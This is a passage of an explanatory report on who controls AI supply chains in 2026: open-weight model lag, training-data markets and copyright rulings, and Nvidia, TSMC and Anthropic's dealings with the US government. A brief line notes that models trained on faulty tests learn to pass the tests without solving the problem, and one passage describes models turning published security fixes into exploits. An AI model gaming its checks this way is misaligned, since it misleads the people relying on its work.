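Even if enforced, 4E091 would have missed important models. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, well above the threshold, but that GPT-5 was below it. The rule also exempted published weights, so it didn't cover open models, the best of which are Chinese. It would mainly have affected where American companies could keep copies of their own closed models, which they already had strong commercial reasons to guard.

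Weights are much harder to control than chips. Sastry and colleagues (2024), cited by Akimitsu, argue that compute is easy to govern because authorities can detect it, measure it and deny it to particular people, and because few companies produce it. Weights have almost none of these properties. They are a file, which can be copied for one user without leaving less for others.

The weights of Kimi K3 occupy 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the download takes

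(1.56 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) / 10⁹ bits per second ≈ 12,500 seconds

or about three and a half hours. A customs officer might notice a pallet of servers, but not this.

Running Kimi K3 requires at least 12 Nvidia H200 chips, or two standard servers, to hold its weights, since each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory. A company with many users needs far more. Controls on chips can therefore limit how widely someone uses a model they already have.

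### The open-weight models of late 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro was probably the strongest of these models. Moonshot first offered it on its own servers on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

DeepSeek competes more on cost. Its V4 Flash model, from July, has 304 billion parameters and cost $0.14 per million input tokens. In tests by Artificial Analysis, it cost about three cents per task, while the models that beat it cost 40 cents to $3. Its successor, V4.1 Flash, already runs partly on Huawei's chips.

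Two Western companies released open models around the same time. Mistral, a French developer, published its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative to the Chinese models. Ergo completed 65 per cent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 85 per cent, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Buyers who don't want to depend on a Chinese developer therefore have some choice, though Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests.

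### How far behind they are

The usual way to measure the lag of an open model is to find the first closed model that scored at least as well:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of that closed model

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this method to the Artificial Analysis index and found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 with a lag of 3.4 months. The same method gives a much shorter lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55. Only Claude Opus 5.5 had scored higher, with 58. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so the lag was about one month, or six weeks if measured to the promised release of Kimi's weights.

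Other measures put open-weight models several months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects results from a general index and from tests of particular skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute.

| Measure | Published | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | October 2025 | About 3 months |
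| Epoch AI's general index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Artificial Analysis index (GLM-5.2) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, cyber skills | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Artificial Analysis index (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | October 2026 | About 1 month |

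The measures differ mainly because they test different skills. General indexes rely on well-known benchmarks, which every developer can prepare for. Open models seem to be further behind on less familiar tests, so a lag of four to seven months is a safer summary than one month. The figures also compare open models only with closed models that outsiders can test, and a developer's unreleased models may be much further ahead.

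### Who uses them

The most detailed public data on model use comes from OpenRouter. In spring 2026, two Chinese models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, handled about 49 per cent of the coding tokens on the platform, according to Digital Applied, a marketing agency.

This figure is a poor guide to the whole market, because OpenRouter's data leaves out direct sales and its users are developers who like to switch between models. Free trials also distort the rankings, since developers send a lot of work to a model while it costs nothing. And some Chinese models are closed. Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through Alibaba's servers, so its share doesn't count as use of open weights.

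OpenRouter's data also excludes companies' use of downloaded models on their own machines. This use is important for control, and neither OpenRouter nor the model's developer sees it. Some downloadable models can now run on a good laptop, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which Willison calls "truly astonishing". Nobody can confidently say what share of the world's AI use involves open-weight models.

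### Whether a few months' delay matters

For most commercial work, a model several months behind is probably good enough. A company that summarises documents, answers customers or writes routine software needs a reliable model at a reasonable price. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annual revenue above $65 billion. A company that loses access to Claude could switch to one of these models, but it would give up some quality and have to adapt and retest its software.

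The same revenue figure shows that many customers still pay for the strongest model. A small advantage can be worth a lot in long tasks. If a model completes each step of a 50-step job correctly 99 per cent of the time, it finishes the job without an error about 61 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, that falls to about 36 per cent.

In some fields a new model can do things its predecessors couldn't do at all. Willison quotes the results of a test in which Anthropic's security researchers gave several models 100 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws. Claude Mythos Preview took full control of the program in 6 per cent of its attempts, and GLM-5.3 in 4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, both released earlier in 2026, never succeeded. So for a few months, only the organisations Anthropic had selected could use a publicly known model with this ability, and they could look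 for flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools.

That head start ended when Zhipu released GLM-5.3. The developers of the Firefox web browser publish the code for security fixes before users receive the update, and Epoch AI later used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six releases, for about $1,000 each. Anthropic could still refuse access to Mythos, but anyone with a few servers could get the ability by downloading GLM-5.3's weights.

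## Training data: purchase, licensing and substitutes

A company that builds its own model instead of using a finished one with open weights needs data as well as chips. Most kinds of training data have many sellers, so a developer that loses one supplier can usually find another quickly. The main exceptions are records that their holders don't share, such as users' conversations with a popular AI assistant.

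### The kinds of data and who holds them

A developer trains a model to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, mostly from websites, books and news. The developer then makes the model more useful with examples that experts write and grade. Agents, which are models that carry out long jobs with software, also need practice tasks. Each task has a simulated program, an assignment and a checker that tests whether the model succeeded. Once the product is on sale, users show the developer where it fails.

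| Kind of data | Who holds it | Who can close it to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Millions of site owners, plus free archives of old pages | Each owner, for new copying of its own site |
| Books, news and other licensed works | Authors and publishers | The owner, where courts require permission for training |
| Expert-written examples | Data companies that hire the experts | Almost nobody, since experts can work for another company |
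| Tasks for training agents | Data companies and the developers themselves | Almost nobody, since others can build similar tasks |
| Users' interactions | The company that runs the service | That company |
| Business records | Banks, hospitals, legal publishers and others | The organisation that keeps them |

In Cen and colleagues' map of company dealings, data scored 260 on the 10,000-point index, less than half the score for compute. But the map omits private records, because a company that doesn't share its data has no deal to announce.

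### Meta's stake in Scale AI

Scale AI hires people to write, label and grade training examples. Its customers included Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta. Verdict, citing Reuters, puts its 2024 revenue at $870 million, of which Google paid $150 million. Google had planned to spend $200 million in 2025.

On 12 June 2025, Meta announced that it would invest $14.3 billion in Scale and hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang (O'Brien, 2025). Meta received a 49 per cent non-voting stake in a deal that valued Scale at more than $29 billion (Axios, *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake*, 2025). Wang stayed on Scale's board.

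A data supplier learns a lot about its customers' plans because each order describes a skill the customer wants to improve in its model. OODA Loop reports concern that Meta would see its rivals' work through Scale. Scale's customers worried more about this exposure, an example of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, than about Scale no longer serving them.

Within days of Meta's investment in Scale, Google was reportedly planning to leave and had already talked to Scale's competitors about taking over much of the work. Microsoft and xAI were also looking to pull back, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, first said that OpenAI would keep working with Scale, but within a week a spokesperson confirmed that it was phasing out that work. Fortune reports that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data and that OpenAI had begun to reduce its reliance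 on Scale before Meta invested, so the deal explains only part of OpenAI's departure.

OpenAI turned to companies including Mercor, according to BitDegree, which cites Bloomberg. Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors and researchers to judge and correct models' answers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Mercor's revenue grew by 70 per cent to $614 million in the first half of 2026 and that its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Newer suppliers have grown even faster. Investors valued one of them, AfterQuery, at $300 million in April 2026 and reportedly at $3.2 billion in September, according to TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？* (2026).

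Scale turned towards business customers under a new chief executive, according to *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026). In December 2026, it cut dozens of jobs in the unit that serves AI developers. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) still lists OpenAI and Google among that unit's customers, so the two companies may not have cut ties with Scale completely.

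Like Scale, Mercor seems to lack power over the model developers it supplies, although the headline of *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) calls it an outsourcing company that could choke OpenAI and Anthropic. According to its accounts, Mercor gets 91 per cent of its revenue from model developers and passes about two-thirds of its total revenue on to its contractors. Those contractors could sign up with a competitor. Meta stopped using Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not returned by July.

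Meta's stake in Scale didn't meet all its needs either. A year after the deal, Meta was drafting its own engineers to label data, which caused a revolt in its 6,500-person Applied AI unit, according to *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026). Using engineers this way is expensive and unpopular, but it lets a developer produce expert data without an outside supplier. Data labelling fails Dylan's tests for a chokepoint because buyers have other suppliers, newcomers can enter easily, and developers can do the work themselves.

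### Blocking crawlers and selling licences

Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. A site owner can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Crawlers can ignore the request, so some owners also pay a company such as Cloudflare to detect and block them.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the websites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. In about a year, site owners had put about 5 per cent of C4's text off limits to AI crawlers, and 28 per cent of the text from its most important and best-maintained sites. Developers that copied these sites before the restrictions still have the text. Newcomers can get old pages from free archives, but must pay for recent material or do without it.

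Reddit, the discussion site, requires a licence for any commercial use of its data and has sold licences to Google and OpenAI. According to press reports in Cen and colleagues' dataset, OpenAI's licence costs around $70 million and both deals expire in 2027. That price is small for a leading developer but large for a start-up. Reddit was reconsidering such deals in 2026 because Google's AI summaries were reducing visits to websites. It could refuse to renew, but it would lose income that its chief executive calls "very meaningful". The revenue category that includes data licensing brought in $35 million in one quarter of 2025.

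How much publishers can charge for training data depends partly on whether developers need their permission to use it. In the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, newly unsealed papers about the company's use of paywalled articles could strengthen publishers in licensing talks, according to *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026). The Trump administration has taken OpenAI's side on training (AFP, *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit*, 2026). In early November, publishers who say OpenAI infringed 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Even if OpenAI wins, it may keep paying for new articles that it can't otherwise access.

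### Copyright rulings and settlements

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges consider the purpose of the copying and whether it harms the market for the original, among other factors.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training of Claude on books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) explains. Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, and another judge approved the settlement in July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, according to AP (2026). It is the largest known American copyright settlement, but equals only about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at its 2026 rate of $65 billion a year.

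Alsup also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books and scanning them. At an assumed $20 per copy, 482,000 books would cost less than $10 million, excluding the cost of scanning. Under his ruling, authors can make a developer buy a copy but can't stop it from training on that copy.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another judge in the same court ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, because the authors who sued offered too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. Each judge decided only the case before him, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes, so authors with better evidence could still win.

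The first American appeals court to consider AI training ruled against the developer, a start-up called ROSS Intelligence. ROSS wanted to build a search engine for legal questions. It had about ten million court opinions, which anyone may copy, but it needed examples of good answers. A contractor wrote it about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant". For many of the questions, the writers used headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to opinions in its Westlaw database.

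In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that copying Westlaw's headnotes was not fair use, because ROSS had used them to build a direct competitor. The lower court had found that ROSS copied 2,243 headnotes. ROSS's system only retrieved existing passages, and the appeals court stressed that the case was not about generative AI. Still, lawyers expect others to test the court's reasoning in generative AI cases soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

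### Why a court binds developers unevenly

Copyright law is national, so a developer's legal exposure depends on where it trains and sells its model. A Munich court found OpenAI directly liable for infringement in both the training and the output of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI has customers in Germany whom it could lose, but a developer with no business there can largely ignore such a ruling. In Britain, the picture agency Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image model because it couldn't show that the training had happened in the country. Japan and Singapore have broad exceptions that allow training on copyrighted works.

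American authors could sue a Chinese developer in US courts, but they would struggle to collect damages from a company with few American assets. Even inside the United States, the ROSS ruling binds federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but the main cases against OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are in New York and California.

A developer's wealth also affects whether it can survive a copyright dispute. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that ROSS shut down in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, five years before the appeals court ruled. Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion and stay in business. For the largest developers, copyright has so far worked more like a fee than a ban, and a fee of this size protects them from smaller competitors.

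### Synthetic data and its limits

Developers can also train on synthetic data, generated by their own model or, in distillation, by someone else's. Synthetic data works best when a program can check it. For example, a model might write a thousand solutions to a programming problem. The developer runs each one against a set of tests and trains the next model on those that pass. This replaces some purchased data with computation, so it most helps developers with plenty of chips.

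Errors and omissions can build up if each model learns only from the last. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a certain rare disease, and a model generates 1,000 texts to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 37%

If a model's output never mentions a rare disease, a successor trained only on that output can't learn about the disease, and neither can any later model in the chain. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) demonstrated this effect, called model collapse. The models in the study lost rare material first and eventually produced nonsense. But *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models avoided collapse when the researchers kept the original human data and added synthetic data to it. Synthetic data can therefore greatly extend a stock of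 human text, but it is a poor replacement for the whole stock.

Reliable checkers are also hard to build. OpenAI stopped using the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified after it examined 138 of the problems and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on data suppliers. A model trained on faulty tests learns to pass them instead of solving the problem. No program can fully check legal advice or a medical judgment, which helps explain why developers still pay Mercor's experts. Some researchers expect simulated tasks to replace part of this work, and in July 2026 Mercor bought a company that builds them.

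### Data that rivals can't buy

The best argument that data concentrates control is that developers can learn from their users. People constantly correct an assistant, rephrase their requests and abandon bad answers, and its developer can use this data to improve it, subject to privacy law and its own terms of service. The better assistant then attracts more users, who provide more data, and a competitor without users can't buy equivalent data.

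Web search offers the best evidence that data from users can give a company an advantage over its competitors. In 2024, US judge Amit Mehta found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and that this data helped it improve its results. In September 2025, he ordered Google to share some of the data with competitors. A government with authority over the company can therefore weaken such an advantage.

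More data of the same kind brings diminishing returns. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that a model's prediction error includes a part that depends on the amount of training data, D:

data-related error ∝ 1 / D^0.28

Ten times as much data cuts the data-dependent part of the error by about 48 per cent, since 10^0.28 is about 1.9. The other parts don't change. Hoffmann and colleagues measured this on ordinary text, so a smaller amount of unusually informative user data could reduce the error more than the formula implies.

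User data seems to help AI companies but not to decide which of them leads. Meta has billions of users on its social networks, yet it invested in Scale because its AI research had fallen behind. Moonshot has far fewer users than OpenAI or Google, but its Kimi K3.1 Pro beat some of their best models on a general index in October 2026. Both comparisons are imperfect, because social media posts differ from conversations with an assistant, and Moonshot may have gained indirectly from Claude's users if Anthropic's accusations of distillation are true.

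Recordings of skilled people at work may be scarcer than conversations. Meta began collecting data on its employees' work to train AI, then paused the programme in June 2026 after privacy complaints, according to IBTimes UK's *'Watching Really Smart People'* (2026). Such data is for sale in China, where Huxiu reports quotes of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a single record of a user's actions in an app and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a work task. Ten thousand of the cheaper records would cost 10 to 30 million yuan, or roughly $1.5 million to $4.4 million. The founder of one profitable app was tempted to sell after seeing what developers such as DeepSeek would pay. These prices suggest that developers value the data and that holders will sell some of it.

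Business records give their owners power in narrower markets. Thomson Reuters trained its own AI search on its headnotes, which summarize points of law in court opinions, and used copyright to stop ROSS, a competing legal search company, from doing the same. The opinions were free, so ROSS could have paid lawyers to write every training question from scratch, but that would have taken more time and money. A bank or hospital can keep its files from every AI developer and still run a bought or downloaded model on them. That may give it a better product than its competitors have, but it doesn't stop anyone else from training a frontier model.

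## Dominant companies: what Nvidia, TSMC and Anthropic could decide

Within the export controls that governments set, companies decide who gets their chips and models. Nvidia can choose which customer's order to fill first, TSMC can raise the price of making a chip, and Anthropic can forbid some uses of Claude. Their freedom to make these choices shrinks quickly when the US government wants something else.

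### Nvidia's hold on its customers

By Akimitsu's rough figure, Nvidia makes about 86 per cent of accelerator sales. When orders exceed supply, it has to ration its chips. Huang said in 2024 that the company tried to allocate them fairly, but customers have no published rule to hold it to. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to favour buyers that can't design their own chips, because without them it would depend even more on a few giant cloud companies. One such buyer is CoreWeave, an American company that rents out Nvidia accelerators. Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave and agreed in September 2025 to pay for any computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion.

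Software keeps many buyers from leaving Nvidia. A developer who builds a model in PyTorch, a popular programming framework, rarely writes code directly in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. But PyTorch relies on Nvidia's libraries to multiply matrices and move data between chips, and Nvidia's engineers have tuned those libraries for years. On another company's chip, the same model may run slowly until someone rewrites parts of it.

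Rewriting software for a rival chip costs about the same whether a company buys a hundred chips or a million. If the rewrite costs $50 million and each rival chip saves $5,000 (both invented figures), switching pays off only for a company that buys more than 10,000 chips.

Google and Amazon buy far more than that, and both design their own accelerators. Google has used its tensor processing unit (TPU) since 2015. A TPU contains a large grid of simple units that multiply and add numbers, then pass the results straight to their neighbours. This means it reads from memory less often than a general-purpose chip, but it handles fewer kinds of calculation. Amazon's equivalent is Trainium.

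Anthropic uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's chips. In October 2025, it agreed to use up to a million TPUs, and Amazon said the same month that it had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips running in a cluster built for Anthropic. So Nvidia has the least control over some of the companies best able to train frontier models. Smaller developers can also rent TPUs and Trainium chips, but only from cloud companies that sell competing models.

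### Huang's resignation and return

Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026) notes that the company gave no reason. The resignation followed press reports alleging that he had an affair with a suspected Chinese spy who had once worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over smuggling. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, took over temporarily.

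On 17 November, Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee national security and export controls. Its three members are independent directors. The company's trade compliance team now reports to them directly, so they will probably learn of problems sooner than the board used to. But they still have a duty to shareholders, who profit from extra sales, and no outside regulator sits on the committee.

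Nvidia's chairman, Harvey Jones, told investors the same day that the company did not intend to bring Huang back. Nvidia's shares were falling fast. *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that by that Friday, the Nasdaq stock index had lost all its gains for the year. Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* cites a Semafor report that Trump spent the week calling for Huang's return, then phoned into a board meeting to argue for it.

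The board announced on 23 November that it had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. Nvidia said that input from "senior levels of the United States government" had made it confident his return posed no national security risk. The directors would continue their own investigation, and the company would hire a chief compliance officer. Federal authorities were also still investigating. The shares rose by as much as 34 per cent that morning, enough to reverse a fall of about a quarter.

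It is hard to tell whether President Trump's push or Nvidia's collapsing share price changed the directors' minds. Trump had no legal power to choose the company's chief executive, but his administration licenses its exports, so the directors had good reason to want his goodwill. The share price alone could also have been reason enough. Gioino (2026), in *'Totally involved': Trump says 'I convinced' Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang*, reports that Trump said the slide was "probably" a factor in his push, though the long term mattered more to him.

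Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, called Trump's support for Huang "a huge victory" for China because it showed that the president still believed in selling technology there, according to The Straits Times. But while Huang's friendship with Trump got him his job back, it did not restore Nvidia's old export rules. The Commerce Department had issued its rule on remote access while Huang was out of office, and the rule stayed in force when he returned.

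### The halt in shipments to Southeast Asia

Three days after Huang's return, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturers to halt deliveries of Nvidia-based servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Dell and Supermicro, which build the servers, told buyers in those countries that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) says it was unclear whether the halt was temporary.

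The new rule allows shipments to those countries with a licence, and buyers headquartered in the United States don't need one. If Nvidia stopped every order, it went further than the law required. It had already stopped shipping H200s that the government had licensed for sale to China. A company that fears prosecution or another Senate hearing may well decide that a legal sale isn't worth the risk.

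The halt also shows how much power Nvidia has over companies it doesn't own. Dell and Supermicro had taken the orders themselves, but neither can risk losing its supply of Nvidia chips. The effects reached their customers' customers. According to Nanos and colleagues, some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

### What TSMC could charge

Customers who leave Nvidia for Google's or Amazon's chips still depend on TSMC, which makes chips for all three companies. TSMC could probably charge these companies much more than it does. Suppose it sells a wafer for $18,000 and the wafer gives 60 working dies of the size Nvidia uses (both figures are rough assumptions). Each die costs $300, or 1 per cent of the price of a $30,000 accelerator. If TSMC doubled its wafer price, the accelerator would cost only $300 more to make.

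TSMC has raised its prices, and its gross margin was close to 60 per cent in 2025. But it has reasons not to charge as much as it could. A customer that felt exploited could pay Samsung or Intel to catch up, and TSMC needs chip designers to trust it with their plans.

TSMC's control over schedules probably matters more. A new factory takes years to build, so in the short run TSMC's packaging capacity limits how many accelerators anyone can sell. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that Nvidia would take about 60 per cent of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging in 2026. Google and Amazon can't use the capacity that goes to Nvidia, so TSMC partly decides how fast Nvidia's competitors can grow.

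TSMC can't easily use any of this against the US government, because it needs ASML's machines, American deposition tools and American design software. In 2020, the United States extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei, which had provided about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue the year before. TSMC complied, even though American chip designers had no adequate substitute for its factories. It stopped taking Huawei's orders that May and ended shipments in September.

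### Checking whom a chip is for

After Huawei obtained TSMC's chips through Sophgo, the Commerce Department told foundries to presume that processors from the 16 nm generation or a more advanced one are restricted AI chips.

A foundry can set it aside if the designer has American approval or meets the rule's conditions for trusted designers. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company must confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A recent phone processor has about 20 billion and Nvidia's A100 has 54 billion, so the limit separates the two fairly well. Counting at the packaging stage also catches designers who order several small dies and join them into one large chip.

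But TSMC can't identify a front company by counting transistors. It has to investigate the customer, and it has a strong incentive to do so. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more over the chips that reached Huawei. Washington in effect relies on TSMC to help enforce its export controls, because the company sees designs and orders that American officials don't.

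### The plants in Arizona

TSMC began mass production of 4 nm chips in Arizona in late 2024. In March 2025, it raised its planned investment there from $65 billion to $165 billion, for six factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. It expects the site to have about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2 nm and more advanced chips when the factories are complete.

These plants will give the United States some protection against a blockade or earthquake in Taiwan, but they won't make it independent of Taiwan for many years. In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC showed the first wafer of Blackwell chips from Arizona, but such wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Taiwan's government also requires TSMC's foreign factories to stay at least a generation behind its best ones at home, which keeps American customers dependent on the island.

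The Arizona plants also give the US government more power over TSMC. It already controls much of what TSMC may sell, because TSMC uses American tools, and the plants put part of TSMC's production under US jurisdiction. In a crisis, the government could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make the plants fill American defence contracts first. TSMC can still refuse to expand further, but it can't move the existing plants to Taiwan.

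### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Nvidia and TSMC mostly gave way when the US government told them whom not to supply. Anthropic's dispute arose because the government wanted more from the company, which refused.

The US military began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept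 that term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. These dates come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion.

The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and his department then ordered its removal within 180 days. The two men also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

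That last measure was by far the most dangerous. Anthropic's own defence contract, signed in 2025, was worth at most $200 million, about 0.3 per cent of its annual revenue at the 2026 rate. But Amazon and Google, which provide much of its computing power, are defence contractors. If the department had enforced the ban strictly, Anthropic could have lost the chips that Claude runs on.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in the two uses Anthropic had prohibited, mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The department objected instead to a supplier having the final say. Thayer (2026) makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal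 Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that commanders can't plan around a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses.

Anthropic wanted binding assurances on the two prohibited uses. It also argued that the government was punishing it for disagreeing and could do the same to any federal contractor whose views the government disliked, according to Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

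If the department had no interest in either use, the prohibitions should have restricted it little. But someone has to decide what counts as autonomous warfare, and the two sides had already argued over whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation under way abroad. That gave the department a fair reason to look for another supplier, but the reason does not seem to extend to a contractor's unrelated business with Anthropic.

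### What the courts decided

Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and again on 27 August. Lin found no credible threat behind the designation and concluded that it was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Lin permanently blocked the measures before the court but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

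The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, instead refused in April to suspend the label while the case went on. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

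On 25 September, the court upheld the label by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk, since the restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not because Anthropic supports more regulation of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

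Much of the legal dispute is about whether a supplier must intend harm to count as a risk. The majority thought it was enough that a product might refuse a task. On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

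The case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full D.C. Circuit to take it, because that court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and those that contractors run for it. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's other business with those contractors, unless a higher court overturns it.

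### Who depends on whom

The three companies have very different positions:

| Company | Customers' main alternatives | American measure against it | What Washington would lose without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | TPUs and Trainium, for those who can adapt their software | Export licences | Most of the new computing power for American AI |
| TSMC | Samsung and Intel, which are behind in the most advanced chips | Foreign direct product rule and customer checks | Nearly all leading-edge processors |
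| Anthropic | OpenAI, Google and open-weight models | Exclusion from military systems | One of several strong models |

A dominant company answers to any government that controls something it can't do without, so it arguably governs its layer of the supply chain only while those governments allow it. Nvidia can refuse sales that Washington permits, but it can't openly make a sale that its home government has forbidden. TSMC is Taiwanese, but it was the US government that cut it off from Huawei.

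But governments need these companies too. Trump was plainly worried about how Nvidia's troubles were affecting the stock market. The Commerce Department relied on Nvidia to audit Megaspeed, and it relies on TSMC to identify suspicious customers. Even the Pentagon allowed itself as long as six months to remove Claude. Officials who need a company's knowledge to write and enforce a rule will usually listen to its objections. Nvidia's lobbying probably helped it win permission to sell H20s and H200s.

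This gives companies influence over policy, but it's a weak basis for threats. To meet Dylan's conditions for leverage, a company would have to hurt the government more than itself and then withstand whatever followed. Nvidia could hardly stop selling chips to American customers, who provide most of its revenue, and a president could use the Defense Production Act to make it fill defence orders first. The government can also investigate the company, deny it licences or bar it from contracts without a new law.

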